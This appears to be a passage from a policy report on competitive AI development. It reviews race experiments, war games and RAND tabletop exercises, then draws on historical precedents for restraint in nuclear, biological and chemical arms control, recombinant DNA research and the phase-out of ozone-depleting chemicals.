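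Players earned units worth 2 pence each. In each round, both got 1 unit if they both chose Safe and 2 if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end also won a prize of 100 units (£2), which tied players split. But a winner who had ever chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk the loser didn't face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups. With a 90 percent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 45 percent chance of a setback.

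These are the expected earnings, in units, of players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

For such players, the 60 and 90 percent versions are both stag hunts, while in the 10 percent version Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. Real players could mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which made playing Unsafe occasionally attractive. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe round was enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum risk, that one round carried a 10 percent chance of a setback and raised expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

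### What the experimenters predicted

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses before they collected the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. It excludes the first round because players have no earlier move to react to.

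The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both maximums, and the gambles they picked did not predict how they raced. At that rate, a winner under the 90 percent maximum had roughly an even chance of losing everything.

People may still respond to larger differences in risk. After seeing these results, the experimenters added the 10 percent version, whose players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But they recruited these players later, and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of players in the 60 percent version. The difference in how often the two groups chose Unsafe is not statistically significant in the regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, so it is unclear how much of it the lower risk explains.

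### How players reacted to each other

The more striking results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after seeing the data. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player whose own last choice was Safe, the regression coefficient is 0.607, an odds ratio of about 1.8. If such a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe, the chance would be about 65 percent after the rival chose Unsafe.

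The evidence that falling behind encourages Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third. This result is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048) and is not significant if the regression omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that assumes position matters equally in all situations finds no clear effect.

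Exploratory findings deserve less weight because researchers can examine many relationships in the same data, and some will look significant by chance. Results can also depend on the choice of method. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls from 0.607 to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

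Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a rival's Unsafe move may be a reaction to something the player did two rounds earlier. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe these results as associations. A better test would have a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random. The reciprocity finding is still fairly credible because, as Fernández Domingos and Han note, people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also often copy the other player's last move. The claim about falling behind needs an experiment designed to test it.

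### A private risk and a shared one

This experiment differs from the feared AI disaster mainly because an Unsafe player risked only their own earnings. A player who worried about a setback could avoid it by losing. Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent and the rival chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds. A player who also chooses Unsafe every time ties and can expect 6.8 units. A player who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe thereafter finishes half a step behind and gets no prize, but keeps 16.6 units. If the rival's recklessness could ruin both players, finishing second would not protect the loser.

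It is hard to predict how a shared risk would change behaviour. Players might be more careful if their choices could hurt somebody else, and both would have a reason to want an agreement. But a player who expected the rival to race anyway might see little point in holding back alone, as in Tan's model of preemption. The experiment also gave players no way to negotiate, sign an agreement or inspect each other. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later studies add commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown. Until then, the results provide little evidence about whether such measures would work.

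### Earlier experiments on patents and contests

Economists studied races in laboratory experiments long before AI companies began competing. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, few of these experiments let players choose repeatedly whether to go faster by taking more risk. They call Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment a partial exception, because its players competed over many rounds without knowing how their investments would turn out.

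Most of the other work concerns contests in which people compete for a prize and choose how much risk to take. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often take more risk when it improves their standing relative to others, when they are unlikely to win otherwise, or when the winner takes most of the prize. This is some independent evidence that a company far behind may cut corners. But the effect varies with the rules of the contest, the players' gender and whether they won or lost earlier rounds. The finding about how the prize is divided seems the most useful for policy, since a government could change the division. Gan's and Tan's models also support this finding.

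### Intelligence Rising

War games can include much that these experiments leave out, such as negotiation, deception and a catastrophe that hits everyone. In Intelligence Rising, for example, teams lead states and technology companies that are developing increasingly powerful AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 of these games over four years.

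Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that races destabilised the games and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. They also describe how hard it was to reconcile companies' aims with those of states, a difficulty the mathematical models leave out. They note that AI capabilities could change rapidly and profoundly.

The game may itself encourage racing, so this result may not show that people will race even when a disaster would be shared. The designers built the game around competition between teams, and facilitators who expected a race may have steered players towards one or remembered the races best. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which introduced the game, gives its purposes as education, raising awareness and research. The designers also hoped it would promote "shared visions for beneficial AI". A game can teach people about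 the dangers of racing even if it is not a good measure of how often they would race.

The 43 games also had no comparison group, so governments cannot use them to determine which safeguards would work. To find out whether inspection makes agreements last, for instance, researchers would need to run many games with inspectors and many without, keeping everything else the same.

### Exercises with officials

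RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, has run a series of shorter exercises on AGI. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours per session, that implies about 13 players in each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* has since put the number of simulations in the hundreds, with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners among the players.

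The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which was run six times before Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) described it in *Infinite Potential*. Players advise the US president in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They learn from intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

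Players' recommendations depended largely on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and on how dangerous they thought AGI was compared with falling behind China. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about China wanted to speed up American development or hold back the Chinese programme, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

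This fits the introduction's payoff tables, where a change in the estimated risk alone turned one game into another. It also suggests that better information could change a government's policy. Players wanted officials to have a quick way to check whether a company had really built AGI, as it claimed, and whether being first would matter. But the summary by Predd and colleagues does not give the number of players on each side, so readers cannot tell from it which view usually prevails. The script also set China's decision, and no participant could accept or break an agreement on China's behalf. The exercise therefore shows when American advisers might seek an understanding with China, but it did not test whether such an understanding would last.

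Exercises in Europe dealt more directly with what a government can control. RAND Europe ran three sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and in each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of Cabinet. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a crisis in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an open-weight competitor with the same capabilities and few safeguards appears, and the officials lose the leverage they had in the first. The designers wrote this loss into the scenario, so the exercise does not show how likely it is, but it lets officials experience a problem that a plan for restraining one company can easily miss.

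Several other exercises had well-placed players but were not about races. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten sessions in which 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists faced a simulated pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, describe four sessions they ran on rogue AI agents. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start preparing now for the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary. These exercises concern how governments might respond to a crisis, not whether they would slow development before one.

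### From players to boards and cabinets

The experiments and games are most useful for identifying pressures that can change people's choices. In the experiment, players tended to become reckless when a rival did, and the RAND exercises suggest that beliefs about the value of being first can determine whether an adviser wants to race. None of them gives a realistic estimate of how often companies or governments would choose restraint. Girven says RAND's aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

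One reason is that the players have much less at stake than real decision-makers. The Prolific players could earn a bonus of at most £5, and war-game players lose nothing if the game ends in catastrophe. That may make them more reckless than they would be in office. But they also have no shareholders and no fortune that depends on the next model, which could make restraint easier for them than for a real chief executive.

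Real decisions are also made differently. In the experiment, one person had two minutes to choose. A company's decision to delay a model may involve its board, investors, lawyers and safety staff, any of whom can slow or reverse the decision. A cabinet has to consider its legal powers, its allies and the next election. A two-hour war game cannot reproduce all this, even with experienced officials as players.

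## Limits on weapons agreed between rival states

Governments have negotiated limits on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with rivals they distrusted, and some of these limits have lasted for decades.

People often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI policy. Biological and chemical weapons are in some ways a closer match, because much of the equipment that makes them also makes vaccines and pesticides.

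### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had strong reasons to keep them. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), many officials thought the smaller postwar army could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion without the bomb. They also expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

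The American proposal for international control came from Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the US on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which is reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for an international authority with the following powers:

- It would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, including the production of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs.
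- It would bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control.
- It would license and inspect less dangerous work, such as research reactors.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives.

Once this system was working, the US would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use its UN Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment.

Baruch's plan also simplified inspection. Only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any such plant run by a country would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would spread its plants around the world. Baruch admitted that a country that seized one might be able to build a bomb within 12 months, and gave this as a reason to punish violators without a long debate.

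Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Soviet position on inspection later softened, at least on paper. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to show that Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. A few weeks earlier, a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification.

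The Baruch and Gromyko plans each required the other side to take the first risk. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain, Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the US gave up anything important. The US could then have withdrawn, keeping its bombs and knowing more about those resources. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the US early, with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own bombs. As in a stag hunt, each side had reason to fear being the only one to hold back.

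The commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. According to the US Department of Energy's history on OSTI, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

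A fairer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied both sides. One thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed more than the Soviet government thought safe. They suggest an agreement might have been possible in very different circumstances, for example if the two countries had been equally strong, but caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

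The US would face a similar problem if it proposed a limit on frontier AI today, because American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that a country will not accept a plan that locks in a rival's advantage. Soviet history supports the view that a plan must at least avoid this, although fairness alone would not have persuaded Stalin.

Baruch's approach to inspection would also be harder to apply to AI. Data centres have many lawful uses, so inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing. Keeping methods secret would be difficult too. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the American bomb project. The US government also published a technical account of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the spying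 that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader had wartime security. A leader that put off its safety work until just before it built powerful AI would then have little time to do it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

At a news conference in March 1963, President Kennedy worried that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 "instead of four" (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*), and 15 or 20 by 1975 (summary on the website Realtime 1960s). More than sixty years later there are nine: the US, Russia, the UK, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

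The comparison may exaggerate what later agreements achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, and his forecast could have been too high. But many countries did consider building a bomb. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

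The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, but they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. By 1968 the US and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only because of this shared interest.

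The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by keeping track of nuclear material. A government declares how much it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies. They aim to notice if enough for a bomb goes missing, which the agency defines as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Even these small amounts are hard to make. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and raising this to the level used in weapons, about 90 percent, takes an industrial plant.

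Other countries also made it harder or less attractive to build a bomb. In 1974 India tested a device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by coordinating their controls on nuclear equipment. American security guarantees gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own weapons. The US also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to end their weapons work.

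It is difficult to say how much the NPT contributed. Countries that did not want a bomb had little to lose by joining, so members' compliance does not prove that the treaty restrained them. South Africa, for example, secretly built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined in 1991, as its conflicts with its neighbours were winding down. But inspections may have reassured countries that would have built a bomb if they had suspected a neighbour of doing so.

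India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq joined but hid a weapons programme from inspectors, who mainly visited the sites it had declared. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA then introduced a voluntary agreement that gives them wider access. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It now has around 60 warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

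The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has not led to disarmament. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear powers had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February, and in May the third NPT review conference in a row ended without an agreed document.

Inspection also depends on the inspected country's continued cooperation. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the US bombed in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed under threat of further attack. Iran also asked the agency to keep information about its programme confidential. Without inspections, the IAEA cannot verify what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched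 to 60 percent. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material from peaceful use. The dilemma about inspection and security that Zaidi and Dafoe describe is therefore still a practical problem eighty years after Baruch's speech.

An AI version of the NPT would also have to deal with copying. A country that steals a model's parameters, unlike one that steals a bomb, can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) objects to the whole comparison, arguing that atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, while weaponised AI will be neither. This seems right about copying and using a finished model, but training a frontier model is expensive and takes large data centres.

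AI has uses throughout the economy, so a country that gave up frontier AI would lose far more than one that gave up the bomb. That makes a bargain like the NPT's harder to reach, but the leading countries would also have more to share, which makes it easier. One proposal in Hatz's review, called "Chips for Peace", combines safety rules at home with wide sharing of AI's benefits and limits on what non-members can buy. Critics say such a club would divide the world into haves and have-nots, as they say the nuclear regime does. *Silicon Sovereigns* argues that there is no political support for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not even mention an AI agency.

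### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the US would give up biological weapons and limit its work to defence. The US had spent more than two decades developing them. But germs act slowly and can spread unpredictably, and American nuclear forces already deterred an attack. Scientists who advised the government also argued that perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons. Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the US destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

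The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but members may keep dangerous organisms for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, an arrangement Baruch had tried to avoid.

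The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed civilian medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outside scientists settled the question only in the early 1990s, when they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

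Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the US that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed that American work continued in secret despite Nixon's announcement. If other Soviet officials thought the same, the American decision gave them no reason to stop, since they could not check it. They may also have wanted the weapons whatever the US did.

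Members of the convention later tried to add inspections. After more than six years of negotiation, the US rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat, and that inspections could expose secrets of its defence programme and of American companies. Both objections are serious. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a government that destroys a small stock of germs can quickly replace it.

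AI resembles biology in several of these respects. A published model, like a germ, is easy to reproduce, and defensive research often differs from offensive research in how people intend to use the results. For example, a company that tests whether its model can break into computer networks may be trying to prevent such attacks, but it also learns how to carry them out. A treaty that prohibited dangerous AI and left each government to police itself could therefore fail in the same way. But defectors and whistleblowers may provide more useful evidence about AI than they did about Soviet biology, because AI researchers move between companies and can speak to journalists.

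### Chemical weapons

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but allowed countries to keep them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The US and the Soviet Union each built up tens of thousands of tonnes during the Cold War. By the late 1980s these stocks were old and dangerous to store, and other weapons could serve most of the same purposes. Iraq's use of gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population had also shown what might happen if more countries acquired chemical weapons.

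The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, bans possession as well as use. Its members declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed. The convention also sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, with the strictest rules for those with almost no peaceful use. Inspectors visit civilian plants to check that production matches what the government has declared.

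If a member suspects a hidden site, it can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The accused country may cover equipment or limit access to certain rooms to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can block it. In the first 25 years, however, no member asked for one. Governments may have feared retaliatory requests, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

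Chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. American manufacturers helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets, and they urged the Senate to ratify it. They did so partly because poison gas was not an important product for them and staying outside the convention would have restricted their exports. A limit on frontier training, by contrast, would restrict AI companies' main business. They might still accept rules that bind their competitors equally, and the chemical inspections are an example of how to check a private plant without revealing everything in it.

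Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the US in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. This is the clearest success among the four cases, because inspectors could see the weapons and confirm their destruction.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did less to stop governments that were willing to lie. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the US had threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors found gaps in its declaration. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin again in 2017, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. They also held it responsible for attacks with chlorine, which no treaty could eliminate because it is so common in water treatment and industry. In 2018 attackers used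 a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Inspectors had no realistic chance of finding the few grams needed for an assassination.

### Conditions that made agreement easier

| | Baruch Plan | NPT | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
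| Military value | Very high | Very high | Low to the US, high to the Soviet Union | Falling for the major powers |
| Ease of detection | Good with access, which Stalin opposed | Good at declared sites, weaker elsewhere | Poor | Good for large stocks, poor for small ones |
| Countries able to build the weapon | One, with another close behind | Five, and many that could follow | Many | Many |
| Scarce material | Uranium | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None | Some listed chemicals |
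| Timing | During a monopoly | After five countries had weapons | After the US had renounced them | After decades of stockpiling |
| Result | No agreement | Nine nuclear powers, no disarmament | Large secret violation | Declared stocks destroyed, some use |

Military value seems to explain much about which weapons states give up. The US gave up biological and chemical weapons when it had better ones, but it never gave up nuclear weapons. This could suggest that states restrain only weapons they do not want, but Maas argues against such a sweeping conclusion in a Verfassungsblog article. He says people remember the weapons that governments built, forget the ones they abandoned, and then assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. His examples of abandoned projects include radioactive dust weapons and Edward Teller's proposal for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful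 as the one used on Hiroshima. Governments abandoned many such projects because of cost or doubts about feasibility, but they appear to have abandoned a few because of concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

Governments already see great military value in AI, and that value may keep growing. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, a country gains much less from additional nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack. This gave the superpowers a natural point to consider limits. AI has no obvious equivalent, since each country may expect the next advance to be worth more than the last.

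The chemical case suggests that inspection works best when a banned object looks different from a permitted one. Hickey, whom Hatz discusses, draws the same lesson from a 1987 treaty on American and Soviet missiles, and argues that future agreements will depend on telling military AI systems from civilian ones. Often the two do not differ, because the same model can write business software and plan a cyberattack. Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful and argues that checking AI could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if governments concentrate on physical inputs and develop the methods in advance. Inspectors would track AI chips as they now track fissile material, although chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect.

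Few companies can currently build frontier models, which should make an agreement easier. But having few parties is not enough, since the Baruch Plan failed even though it needed only one country to disarm and another to stop developing nuclear weapons. Because private companies lead AI development, a government that signs a treaty must also make its own companies comply, whereas in the 1940s governments owned or funded nearly all nuclear work. Maas lists control by a single institution, long development times and no profitable uses during development among the features that made restraint easier in the past. AI has these features only weakly or not at all.

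The evidence on when rivals should negotiate arms limits is mixed. An agreement in 1946 would have prevented the nuclear arms race, but only the United States had the bomb, so any sequence of steps would have favoured one side. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention came later, when the major powers had similar weapons and knew more about them. By then it was too late to prevent large arsenals, and the NPT left the nuclear ones in place. Waiting until rivals have similar capabilities may be riskier with AI, because copies of a dangerous model could be everywhere by the time the rivals are ready to negotiate.

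According to Zaidi and Dafoe, officials seriously discussed giving up the American monopoly because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what atomic bombs could do. They warn that governments may need to act on AI before seeing a comparable example of the harm it can do. But they also thought, writing in 2021, that two differences could make AI easier to control. The great powers' interests were less directly opposed than those of the US and the Soviet Union in 1946, and the powers knew more about each other.

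Four cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially since several conditions changed together. The Soviet government valued chemical weapons less than biological ones, and chemical weapons were also easier to count, so either difference could explain why the chemical weapons convention worked better. Hatz argues that historical comparisons can still be useful when the technologies differ, because knowing why a nuclear institution would not work for AI helps people design a different one.

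Rivals can also cooperate on safety without limiting what they build. Hatz describes Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. For complex technologies, sharing general information was not enough. Engineers had to work together closely, which required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive details of its own systems. Sharing AI safety methods could be difficult for the same reason if the methods reveal how a developer's best models work.

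## Limits placed on profitable civilian technologies

Frontier AI is mainly a commercial product, so cases where people held back a profitable civilian technology may be closer precedents than arms treaties. Two collections of such cases have shaped the debate.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, covers cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then estimate how much value people gave up and why. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases this way: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more that the group considers plausible but has not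 investigated, including ozone-depleting chemicals and the genetic engineering of humans.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes from Heninger's three cases that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators can enforce them. He thinks scientists have the most influence while a field is young. He also argues that limiting a technology's use slows its development, because producers normally learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, goes further, guessing from a longer list of examples that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

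Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog article lists delays and cancellations of every kind. For example, investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from self-interest. However, many of his examples, such as the sawmills, are not restraint in the sense used here, because nobody gave up the technology for the public good.

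### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the alarm over this work to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, her teacher on a summer course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. He urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the experiment, and Mertz dropped it.

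In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or combine genes from animal viruses with DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Some experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines in 1976.

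The scientists were mostly restraining themselves, but the NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that Congress considered several bills, including one for a total moratorium, but passed none, and that most companies complied voluntarily. But in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that they kept working with the results for a while after discovering the breach, and eventually destroyed them.

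Commercial interest was growing at the same time. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

The NIH relaxed the rules in 1978 and twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions the NIH funded.

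In the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that all this set research back by two or three years at most. It is doubtful that the delay prevented any harm. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, think the fears were greatly overstated. Walters still considers the caution reasonable, because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk, and he thinks the caution increased public trust in scientists.

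Two of the problems could recur with AI. Fredrickson writes that the early restrictions made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were. The 1976 guidelines also lacked a clear procedure for revision, which delayed their relaxation. But the NIH and another federal agency paid for most of the research. This gave the NIH a form of control that no government now has over frontier AI models, which private investors fund.

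### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

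The treaty restrained chemical companies, but it also gave them a market for CFC substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had done early work on substitutes that cost more than CFCs and would not sell while CFCs remained legal. It supported international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Large producers were well placed to make the replacements, so a ban on CFCs cost them much less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell.

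The Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out would have lost more customers and suppliers as membership grew. Once enough countries had joined, joining was better than staying out, much as in a stag hunt. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and richer members paid into a fund that helped them switch away from CFCs.

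By 2021 global consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen to 1.35 percent of its 1986 level, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, write that the Montreal Protocol has begun to heal the ozone hole and has prevented more global warming than any other treaty. But many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the protocol's members agreed to reduce those as well.

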